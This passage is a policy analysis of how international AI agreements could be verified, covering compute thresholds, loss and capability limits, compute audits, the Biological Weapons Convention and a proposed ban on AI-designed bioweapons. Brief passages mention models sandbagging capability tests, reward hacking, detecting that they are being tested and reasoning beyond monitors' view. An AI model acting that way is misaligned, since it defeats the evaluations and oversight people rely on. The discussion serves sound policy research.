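The parties could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but they would then have to monitor more and smaller sites, including many whose operators have no interest in frontier AI. Eventually they would have to look for hidden sites too small to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first, because inspectors can monitor a known chip however low the threshold is.

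A fixed threshold may already be too high. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without slowing its research or exceeding 10^26 operations in any single run. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic has urged lawmakers since June to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. Miotti and Aguirre would also require licences from 10^25, so their proposals would cover many models that fall well below the thresholds for their outright bans.

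backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post, calls Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on compute. One reply points out that "most" Claude models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more than 10^26. How bad the news is depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs, which nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence.

Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies use huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, even if no single run is very large. The disclosure therefore undermines a limit on individual runs much more than it undermines efforts to track a company's total compute.

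Two other trends make thresholds harder to enforce. Developers are learning to spread training across several sites, each of which may be too small to attract attention. Some graphics chips sold for gaming are also nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, according to Harack and colleagues. A registry that included them would have to track far more owners. Exempting them would make a treaty easier to run but leave a growing gap in its coverage.

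### Limiting capability instead

Governments could avoid this problem by limiting what models can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed something close to this in November 2026. Under his proposal, labs would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and on other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

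Loss has some advantages as a limit. It is a single number, it does not reach a ceiling as quickly as most tests do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It can also serve as a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

The main weakness of a limit on pretraining loss is that it leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss. On a broad index of capability, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than both but scored only 137, as 机器之心 notes. On OpenAI's scale, a minimum allowed loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.876, and allowed the more capable o3, whose loss was 0.902.

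Kaplan also objects that customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so a company could let the figure look worse at almost no cost. Kaplan's other objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with scores falling from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest. This is thin evidence, because the strongest model was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. But stronger pretraining makes models harder to monitor, because it lets them do more without writing their reasoning down.

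A common limit on loss would require a common test text. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 by OpenAI's measure, and Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 by Anthropic's, but the numbers are not comparable. The test text would have to stay secret, or developers could train on it.

Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add scores for general capability, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. These measures cover more of what people fear, but give negotiators no single number to put in a treaty. Kaplan argues that understating a general capability score would hurt a company, since it would have to sell a worse product or lie. This argument is convincing for models sold as products, but less so for models that a company uses only for its own research, which matter most for recursive self-improvement.

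Inspectors enforcing a limit need evidence that a model cannot do something dangerous, and capability tests provide only weak evidence of this. A success shows that the model can complete a task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or more training, or its developer might have trained it to fail. Access to the model during training would help, because inspectors could try to improve its performance themselves and look for signs that someone had suppressed it. They would still have to repeat the tests whenever the developer trained the model further. If the developer published the model's parameters, inspectors could not keep track of every modified copy.

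### Checking a slowdown

Under a slowdown, large training runs may still be legal, so inspectors have to find out how much effort a company is putting into more capable models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job their chips run, including who ran it and which model and data it used. Auditors would sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and the companies would publish the totals. In the paper's example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown. Under a slowdown, it takes 20%, and serving customers takes 51%.

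Simple logs would not be reliable enough once companies had an incentive to cheat. Dean and Larsen estimate that additional checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20% might really be using 26%, nearly a third more than it was allowed. That would still be far below 66%, so the checks could probably confirm a large cut but would miss small violations.

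Auditors also need a rule for deciding which work improves capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, observe that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. This rule would be hard to evade, but it would also restrict safety research and public access to models. They propose exempting some kinds of work, but would rather restrict some harmless work than exempt capabilities research that has been labelled as something else. Any definition would still lead to disputes over particular projects, because a safety team that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful.

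Auditors could also use the same logs to help check compliance with Amodei's proposed wait between model generations, since the logs would record which model each internal job used. They would have to confirm that staff and agents were not using the new model for capabilities research labelled as safety work.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the company's own figures on how it divides its compute, how much of its AI research AI does by itself and how well people oversee its agents. The outside evaluators that Amodei promised in September would monitor these figures, making them more credible to Americans. Wagman points out that evaluators inside companies do not solve the problem between rival states, because Beijing and Washington would each still have to decide whether to believe the evaluators in the other's country.

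### What can be checked now

Estimates of readiness vary with the kind of limit:

| What the parties want to confirm | How ready the methods are | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at declared sites are switched off | Ready, if inspectors have access | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Nobody has an undeclared site with 10,000 or more H100s | Mostly ready, unless someone is actively hiding the site | Koopmanschap and Barten |
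| Nobody has an undeclared site with 1,000 H100s | No reliable method | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| States are using pooled AI resources for a shared project as agreed | Ready | Harack and colleagues |
| Data centres are following rules about what they compute | Not ready; feasible after about five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| AI-enabled weapons are following detailed rules | Very limited now, and still limited after five years | Harack and colleagues |

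The five-year estimate already allows for rapid efficiency gains and for training spread across many sites. Harack and colleagues think companies might design and install devices outside the chips after only a few months of focused work, although the network version still needs research into its cost and difficulty. New features inside chips would take much longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the mechanisms treaties need most will take 18 months to four years of research, then another four years to reach enough chips. After those five and a half to eight years, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough for the plan to work.

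Baker and colleagues also expect that cheaters could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Their agreement with Harack and colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks, because Miles Brundage worked on both studies and neither group had a finished system to test. All these estimates also depend on governments paying for the work and letting inspectors in.

In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who writes as a non-expert, expects that if a pause began before verification tools were ready, governments would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. This fits Koopmanschap and Barten's view that a complete shutdown is the dependable last resort. A shutdown would also cut off many people who use AI for ordinary work. Better verification would let those data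 centres reopen for permitted uses, which would make a pause much less disruptive and so easier for governments to accept.

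## The Biological Weapons Convention and its lack of inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975 without inspectors, and governments still disagree about what inspectors could usefully look for. Under a limit on AI training, inspectors could at least count chips and measure electricity use. Most proposals against AI misuse concern biological weapons, so their supporters must either build on the BWC or work around it.

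### What the treaty forbids

Under Article I, a party may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, for example, but it breaks the treaty if it grows them for a weapon. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports on the treaty's meetings, explains this "general purpose criterion" in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Because the rule does not depend on a list of organisms, it covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet and any that someone might design with AI.

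Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned that use, and in 1996 the BWC's parties agreed that it would also breach the convention.

Article IV requires each party to prohibit and prevent the activities the treaty bans on its own territory, usually through criminal law. The treaty applies to companies, terrorists and individual scientists only through these national laws. Article V obliges parties to consult one another about problems, and Article VI lets any party complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate.

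Russia used both procedures in 2022, when it accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine denied it, and a week of consultations in Geneva did not resolve the dispute. Russia then asked the Security Council to investigate, but only Russia and China voted in favour. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) describes years of Russian disinformation about these laboratories. The treaty provided no neutral inspectors who could disprove the accusation, and the United States could have vetoed an investigation even if the accusation had been true.

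### What the treaty lacks

The BWC has 189 parties, and four more states have signed it without ratifying. In The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres names three things it lacks: a permanent body to assess new science, a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, and a way to verify compliance. A small support unit in Geneva organises meetings and collects documents, but it has no power to inspect anything. The nuclear and chemical treaties give outsiders much more to work with:

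| | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | The International Atomic Energy Agency | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Nobody |
| What states declare | Nuclear material and the plants that handle it, except in the five recognised nuclear powers | Weapons stocks, and plants that make or use certain chemicals | Laboratories, defence research and unusual outbreaks, in yearly reports that the treaty text does not require |
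| What happens after a suspicion | The agency can ask for a special inspection | Any party can demand an inspection at short notice | Parties can consult one another or go to the Security Council |

The yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, are the closest thing the BWC has to a declaration system. They vary in quality and many states do not take part, according to *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University.

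The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate a suspected biological or chemical attack. This power covers only alleged use, so it would not help uncover a secret production plant. Governments are also disputing the power itself. Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), from Russian state media, reports that Russia and 17 other countries asked Secretary-General Guterres in October to review the mechanism.

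### Why biology is harder to inspect

Nuclear inspectors can track material by weight. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so a missing quantity is itself evidence. Biological agents reproduce, which makes tracking them by weight nearly worthless. A bacterium that divided every 30 minutes would have about 280 trillion descendants after a day if it never ran short of food. An inspector who confirmed that a laboratory had destroyed all but one vial would know little about how much it could have the following month.

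Biological weapons programmes are also hard to inspect because they can be small. A programme could occupy a few rooms in a university or hospital, and its staff could destroy the evidence before a visit. Enrichment plants, by contrast, are large, and an army would need tonnes of chemical weapons, made from ingredients that inspectors can list.

An observer also cannot immediately tell from the equipment whether a site is making medicines or weapons because, as Fluegel points out, the same machines and processes can make either. For this reason, some specialists increasingly believe that true verification may be impossible. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that also works on biological threats, adds that biotechnology is now widespread in the economy.

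Article I adds to the problem because its general purpose criterion, which keeps the ban up to date, means that an inspector who finds a dangerous organism must still work out why it is there. Quantities and records can help. Inspectors would have reason to question a vaccine plant with ten times the capacity its orders require, although the excess may have an innocent explanation.

### The Soviet programme

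The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians with the United States and Britain, broke it from the start. During the 1970s it expanded a secret biological weapons programme, partly inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme.

In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but the treaty gave it no way to send in inspectors. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Russia then let British and American teams visit some civilian sites, but the visits ended in the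 mid-1990s without reaching the main military laboratories.

This history suggests that whistleblowers may not expose a secret AI project quickly. If each of 30,000 workers had an independent one in 10,000 chance of telling a foreign government, the chance of exposure would be 95%. Yet it took about 15 years for a senior insider to come forward. The Soviet state watched its scientists, told many of them little and could punish them severely for talking, so their decisions were hardly independent. Inspections might have exposed the program sooner, because some Biopreparat plants had far more production capacity than civilian work could plausibly explain, but inspectors would have needed access to those plants.

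### The protocol that failed in 2001

The Soviet admission, and the discovery of an Iraqi programme after the Gulf War, persuaded the parties to negotiate a binding protocol. By 2001 the chairman had a complete draft. It would have required states to declare certain facilities, including high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited some of these at random, and any party could have asked it to investigate a suspected breach.

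The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, after more than six years of talks, and the negotiations stopped. US officials argued that the checks would not catch a determined cheat, who could leave a secret site off the list. They also feared that visits would expose the secrets of American biodefence programmes and drug companies.

The United States (2021) said it had re-examined the old approach and still thought it would not improve anyone's security. It said it would support practical, voluntary steps towards transparency, but a binding system would have to give "reasonable confidence" that other states were obeying Article I, which contains the ban, and Article II, which requires them to destroy existing stocks.

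That standard is stricter than deterrence requires, since a moderate chance of detection can be enough if the penalty is serious. But the US position has some merit, because a clean report from weak inspections could falsely reassure other governments. The disagreement is over whether inspections must prove compliance or only make cheating riskier.

Later US governments did not revive the protocol. Barack Obama's administration left it aside, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Obama Bioweapons Strategy Skirts Verification Protocol* (2009) reports. Joe Biden's national security adviser sounded more open in *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the U.S. Approach* (2021), which urged delegations to abandon "old all-or-nothing mindsets" and look for new ways to improve compliance.

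### Trump's AI verification system

President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on reckless experiments abroad, warned that many countries were still doing risky research and said he hoped the UN could "play a constructive role".

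The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by an observer who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, gives the fullest account of the proposal. Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on it, and neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. He appeared to read the key sentences from a prepared text, so the observer thinks the administration had probably endorsed them. Russia quickly called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel.

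Trump did not explain how the system would work. The most plausible version would compare what states declare with what others can observe. An AI model could check every yearly report, in any language, against scientific papers, trade records and satellite images. This might reveal an undeclared high-containment building, or a laboratory buying equipment that did not match its stated research. NTI recommends using AI to find signs of illicit work and is pursuing a pilot project to test methods. Fluegel suggests that AI could also help poorer countries prepare their reports, which would give any such system better data.

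But finding an anomaly is much easier than proving a violation. Suppose that ten laboratories out of 10,000 hide weapons work, and that the system flags 90% of those ten and 5% of the innocent ones. It would flag about 509 laboratories, only nine of them guilty. Inspectors could use such a list, but the BWC has no inspectors. Developers would also have very few confirmed weapons programmes to train the system on, and a government that knew what data the system used could falsify that data.

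Fluegel found both enthusiasm and strong scepticism among experts, but none expected AI alone to solve the problem. Trust may be the hardest part, because Russia or Iran would hardly accept an accusation based on an American model they could not examine, and the United States would probably treat one based on a Chinese model the same way. The parties would at least need to agree on the data, the tests and who could challenge a result.

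American officials presented their ideas at an event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. The flyer, the United States' *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as a question for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, investigate outbreaks and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these uses would be valuable for policing a country's own territory but would not show whether another government was cheating.

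According to The Trench, DiNanno said of verification only that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", and he did not mention AI in his closing remarks on the subject. The speakers also sidestepped questions about how anyone would prepare such a system, prove that it worked or keep confidence in it. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) is more favourable and notes that the presence of such a senior official reflected real political attention.

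That attention had produced little by early December 2026. Guthrie's daily reports from the February and August negotiations record no US paper on an AI verification system. The German Marshall Fund's *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy* (2026) says the White House reportedly told several agencies in August to examine how to counter AI-enabled biological threats. That review may improve American defences, but it does not check compliance with the treaty. In December 2025, Fluegel had urged diplomats to treat Trump's speech as a political opening even if the technical idea was weak, and warned that the opening could soon close.

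### The working group and the 2027 review conference

The parties began their own attempt to strengthen the treaty in 2022, three years before Trump's speech, when their review conference set up a working group with 60 days of meetings over four years. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists the seven areas the group covers, including scientific advice, transparency, and compliance and verification. The group works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

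Its draft report would create a standing scientific mechanism. A committee of up to 25 experts would prepare reports, a larger group would review new developments, and temporary groups could study particular topics. Parties would receive a report every year, which would let them regularly assess AI tools for biology. Another mechanism would organise help with peaceful uses of biology, mainly for developing countries. Delegations have linked the two mechanisms politically and want them to have equal prominence.

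The draft proposes that the next review conference set up another working group on compliance and verification, open to all parties. It would not create an inspectorate. Delegations have not yet agreed on what the group should discuss. In February 2026 the United States wanted it to concentrate on Articles I and II, while others also wanted it to cover Article X, which promotes the exchange of biological technology for peaceful purposes. Delegations also disagree about whether every verification measure must be legally binding.

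The negotiators have still made progress. They had provisionally agreed about 60% of the text when the February session began and 75% when it ended. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) puts the figure at 93.5% after the August session. Success is further off than that figure suggests, because nobody has to honour the agreed paragraphs unless the whole report passes, and the unresolved paragraphs include some of the hardest disputes. For instance, exporting countries want to keep control over sales of sensitive equipment, while some importing countries want a way to challenge refusals.

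Guthrie identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that have objected in recent sessions, while the great majority broadly support the draft. Russia's procedural objections had already cut the parties' December 2025 annual meeting from three days to one. The United States has also caused difficulties by opposing language that would let donors such as the European Union contribute to a fund for cooperation. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warns in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

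The group's tenth and last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026 in Geneva, according to the UN disarmament office's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2026). In a video message on the opening day, Guterres said that AI and other new tools were making biology's destructive power easier to obtain and faster to unleash. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* quotes his warning that "technology is outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it". He asked delegations to agree on the report that week and to give the new mechanisms enough people and money.

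The parties' annual meeting, from 14 to 16 December, will set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. If the working group finishes its report, that conference can adopt it. The group's chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, wants some decisions to take effect immediately at the conference, because the next one is not until 2032. If the group fails, Guthrie expects that many states will not want to spend another four years on talks that may fail too. Some delegates have privately discussed using the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. It could support investigations of alleged attacks, but it bans only use, so it would be a poor basis for finding secret production. Even if the conference adopts the report, the new group on verification would not begin discussions until after the 2027 conference, and any inspections would need a further agreement.

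## A ban on using AI to make biological weapons

While diplomats in Geneva negotiated over how to strengthen the BWC, Dario Amodei suggested to the UN Security Council that countries first make narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to build biological weapons. Stanciuc (2026) reports on his speech, given by video link on 23 September 2026, in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI*.

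The ban was one of three requests Amodei made. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes it as an example of an agreement all countries could support. Amodei also asked for systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do and, according to Borenstein and Peltz's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (2026), for common standards on testing, loss of control and misuse. Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) adds that he proposed ways to report serious AI incidents.

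A ban on "using AI to make biological weapons" sets out a purpose but leaves most of the rule unspecified. A government could comply by issuing a one-sentence declaration, or by passing a law that requires every AI company to test its models and every DNA manufacturer to check its customers.

### Why a narrow ban looks easier than a slowdown

A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would let American and Chinese companies go on training and selling models as before, whereas a slowdown would require both countries to give up part of what they are competing for. Both governments also have reason to fear the weapons themselves, since a contagious disease released against a rival may spread back and kill the attacker's own people.

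Most armies have little use for biological weapons. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, when it already had nuclear weapons to deter attack. No government now openly claims a right to biological weapons, and the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have formally renounced them, so negotiators would not have to establish a new norm.

In the earlier calculation, a smaller gain from cheating means a lower chance of detection is enough to deter it. If a state would gain 1 from cheating undetected and lose 6 if caught, a 14% chance of detection is enough, compared with 40% when the gain is 4. But the BWC has no inspectors, so even a 14% chance of detection may be optimistic. The Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing the treaty, so it evidently thought the gain was large.

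The ban might also avoid the main American objection. Borenstein and Peltz report that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure". States could attach a ban on AI bioweapons to bodies and rules they already have. President Trump has promised to enforce the BWC, although he proposed using AI to do it.

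### What the ban would add to the BWC

Article I of the BWC forbids developing biological weapons by any method. A state that used AI to design one would already be breaking the treaty, so a new promise not to do so would add little beyond emphasis. The parties could achieve the same thing by recording at their 2027 review conference that Article I covers work done with AI, as they agreed in 1996 that it covers the use of biological weapons.

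The Biological Weapons Convention is much vaguer about private actors than about governments. Article IV requires each government to prevent weapons work on its territory, but does not specify what that government must require of an AI company or a laboratory supplier. A ban could add to the convention by setting out those requirements.

| Possible duty | Who would carry it out | What it would add | What outsiders could check |
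|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI out of state weapons programmes | Governments | Very little | Very little without inspectors |
| Test and safeguard AI models | AI companies, under national law | A minimum standard of prevention | Test results and the safeguards themselves |
| Limit the release of dangerous open-weight and biology models | Companies, universities and hosting sites | Control over tools that nobody can recall | Whether the parameters are public |
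| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | DNA manufacturers and makers of synthesis machines | A barrier between a design and a real organism | Whether suppliers catch test orders |

#### State weapons programmes

The duty on states needs careful drafting even though it adds little. Scientists use AI to design vaccines against dangerous pathogens, and AI companies test whether their models will answer weapons-related questions. A ban on all AI work connected with biological weapons would stop both. Negotiators could borrow the BWC's general purpose criterion, which allows such work for protective and other peaceful purposes, but the ban would then share the BWC's problem of proving what someone intended.

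#### Testing and safeguards

Amodei wants outside testing of frontier models for four risks, including biological weapons, and wants governments to have the power to block models. According to The Decoder, he compares this to the inspections that aircraft must pass before they fly. An international ban could require each state to adopt a system like this while leaving the details to its own regulators.

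This protection is largely voluntary at present. Representative Greg Casar complained about this after Anthropic reported in September that it had blocked possible weapons research. "Right now, we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction," he wrote, as quoted by Common Dreams. Casar wants Congress to ban such uses of AI. Because the strongest models are American, a US law would address much of the problem before any treaty did.

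#### Open-weight and specialised biology models

Amodei opposes a general ban on open-weight models, although developers cannot recall them, and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Quartz (2026) reports that he would require safety tests for all capable models, open or closed. Under that rule, a developer could still publish most models, but not one that had failed a biology test.

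Specialised biology models need a rule of their own. They learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and many come from universities, which publish them so that others can build on them. They also need much less compute than chatbots, so President Biden's 2023 executive order set a lower reporting threshold for them. Developers had to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the threshold for biology models was 10^23, a thousandth as much. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

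Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. For example, the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, trained its genome model Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. This protection is weaker for an open model, because other people can train it further.

#### DNA synthesis screening

Someone has to turn a computer design into biological material before it can infect anyone. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from commercial manufacturers. Manufacturers that screen their orders compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If they flag a sequence, they check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

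Many large DNA manufacturers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members say they account for about 80% of the world market. But a customer whom one firm refuses can try another outside the consortium. A 2024 US framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise it. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025. An international requirement would matter most in countries where suppliers could otherwise win business by not screening.

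AI also makes screening harder. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in the journal *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software no longer recognised them. The team worked with suppliers to update the software, which then caught about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. The researchers tested this only on computers and made none of the proteins. A treaty should require regular updates and tests of screening software, because any single program it prescribed would soon be obsolete.

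Screening a customer's order works the same way whether the design came from a frontier model, an open model or a textbook. The most useful part of a ban on AI bioweapons might therefore be a screening rule that applies whether or not the customer used AI.

### How Resolution 1540 could carry these duties

The Security Council already has a binding rule on terrorists and biological weapons, Resolution 1540. It adopted the resolution unanimously in April 2004, soon after it emerged that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had been selling nuclear technology through a private network.

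The resolution imposes three kinds of duty on every UN member:

- A state may not support non-state actors that try to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- It must pass and enforce laws against such attempts, including laws against helping or financing them.
- It must control "related materials" through measures such as secure storage, border checks and export controls.

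The last duty is the most promising for governing AI. The resolution's definition of related materials includes equipment and technology that could help someone design a weapon, if a relevant treaty covers them or a state has put them on a national control list. A government could therefore list a dangerous biology model or certain DNA synthesis machines, and would then have to control their export. States could do this today without a new treaty, but the resolution does not clearly require them to list anything.

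The law against helping terrorists would cover an AI company that knowingly assisted them, but would hardly cover one whose model answered a question with a disguised purpose. The Security Council would need to adopt a new resolution to give companies a duty to test their models. It could "decide" that every state must require companies to test advanced models for biological risks, add safeguards to those that fail, and screen DNA orders. The existing committee on Resolution 1540, whose mandate runs until November 2032, could collect national reports and help poorer countries write their laws.

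This route is fast and reaches every UN member, including countries outside the BWC. But the committee cannot inspect laboratories or fine anyone, and a duty aimed at non-state actors would not cover government weapons programmes. Any permanent member could also veto the new text. Several countries complained in 2004 that 15 governments were making law for everyone, and they would probably object more strongly to rules about a technology whose two leading countries are both permanent members of the Council.

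Governments agree most readily about the threat from private groups. Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, warned in October 2026 that AI could amplify the danger from biological weapons, and that he was particularly concerned about non-state actors.

### How much AI helps

The case for these duties depends on uplift, meaning how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Researchers have measured uplift with written tests, planning exercises and laboratory trials, with very different results.

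The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. Its 322 questions, many with images, cover practical problems in virology laboratories. Experts answered questions from their own specialties and could use the internet. In a separate exercise that spring, Anthropic gave small groups up to two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon. Some had AI and others had only the internet, and experts graded the plans.

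Researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio tested whether AI helped novices do better on eight sets of biology problems. The tasks were all on computers, and people had up to 13 hours for the longest. Active Site, another research non-profit, ran a study in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI or with only the internet on five harmless tasks that together resembled the steps needed to produce a virus.

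| Study | With AI | Comparison | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 43.8% correct, by the model alone | 22.1% for expert virologists | OpenAI's o3 |
| Anthropic's planning exercise | Average score of 63% | 25% with only the internet | Claude Opus 4 |
| Scale AI and SecureBio | About 4.2 times as accurate | Novices with only the internet | Several leading models of 2025 |
| Active Site's laboratory trial | 5.2% completed the core tasks | 6.6% with only the internet | Leading models of mid-2025 |

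AI helped greatly with work on paper but made no significant difference to how many novices finished the laboratory work. These results are compatible. Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of making a workable plan, a 5% chance of carrying it out in a laboratory and a 10% chance of using the result successfully. The chance of doing all three is 0.1%. If AI raises the chance of a workable plan to 80%, the total rises to 0.4%. Raising it to 100% would bring the total to only 0.5% if the other two figures stayed the same. Better laboratory work would raise that limit.

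The laboratory result is also less reassuring than it seems because the percentages represent only four people with AI and five without. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Novices with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

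Every model in the table is now well over a year old. An early planning study by RAND, a US research organisation, found no significant benefit from the chatbots of 2023, whereas Anthropic found a large one in 2025. The two studies differed in design, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the general improvement in models. A laboratory trial with the models of December 2026 might not give the same result as Active Site's.

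Developers have mostly responded to this uncertainty with precautions. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its leading models as highly capable in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that they could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026, Anthropic, whose biological tests had been inconclusive, withheld protein design and other advanced biology functions of its most capable model from general users. It had just reported that Claude could design proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in making drugs.

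That month RAND also published a plan for preventing AI-enabled attacks. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, said that AI was advancing very fast in biology but that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). RAND's team is also studying AI agents, which may reduce the expertise an attacker needs.

The trials provide little evidence about trained scientists, even though the people in Anthropic's September cases were researchers. Someone with laboratory skills may gain more from a good plan than a novice, because laboratory work is less of an obstacle for them. But experts also need less help. Finding out which effect is larger would require a trial with skilled participants and harder tasks, and such a trial would be dangerous to publish.

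### Lewis's case against a new agreement

James Lewis (2026), writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, describes calls for an agreement on AI bioweapons as "disconnected from reality". He published *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* three weeks before Amodei's speech, after American researchers had used AI to design new viruses that attack only bacteria.

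Lewis sets three conditions for a serious agreement. The leading powers must see the same threat, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis. They must all want to do something about it, and he saw little sign of that in China or Russia. The talks must also be small, so he would not start at the UN or include company heads in the negotiations. He adds that China might join to slow the United States, since in past arms talks it proposed limits that would restrict American weapons but not its own.

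These conditions are sensible, but they are a stronger objection to a slowdown than to this ban. A rule against one use of AI would hardly slow American companies, so China would gain little by proposing it in bad faith. The Security Council has only 15 members, and it agreed on Resolution 1540 in 2004. Washington and Beijing have also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI since Lewis wrote. But a dialogue is still far from an agreement, and relations among the permanent members are much worse than in 2004.

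Lewis also thinks AI matters less than people fear, because biological weapons are "easy to create, but hard to use". Better designs would not make a disease easier to control or keep it from spreading back to the attacker. As evidence, he says nobody has used such a weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car.

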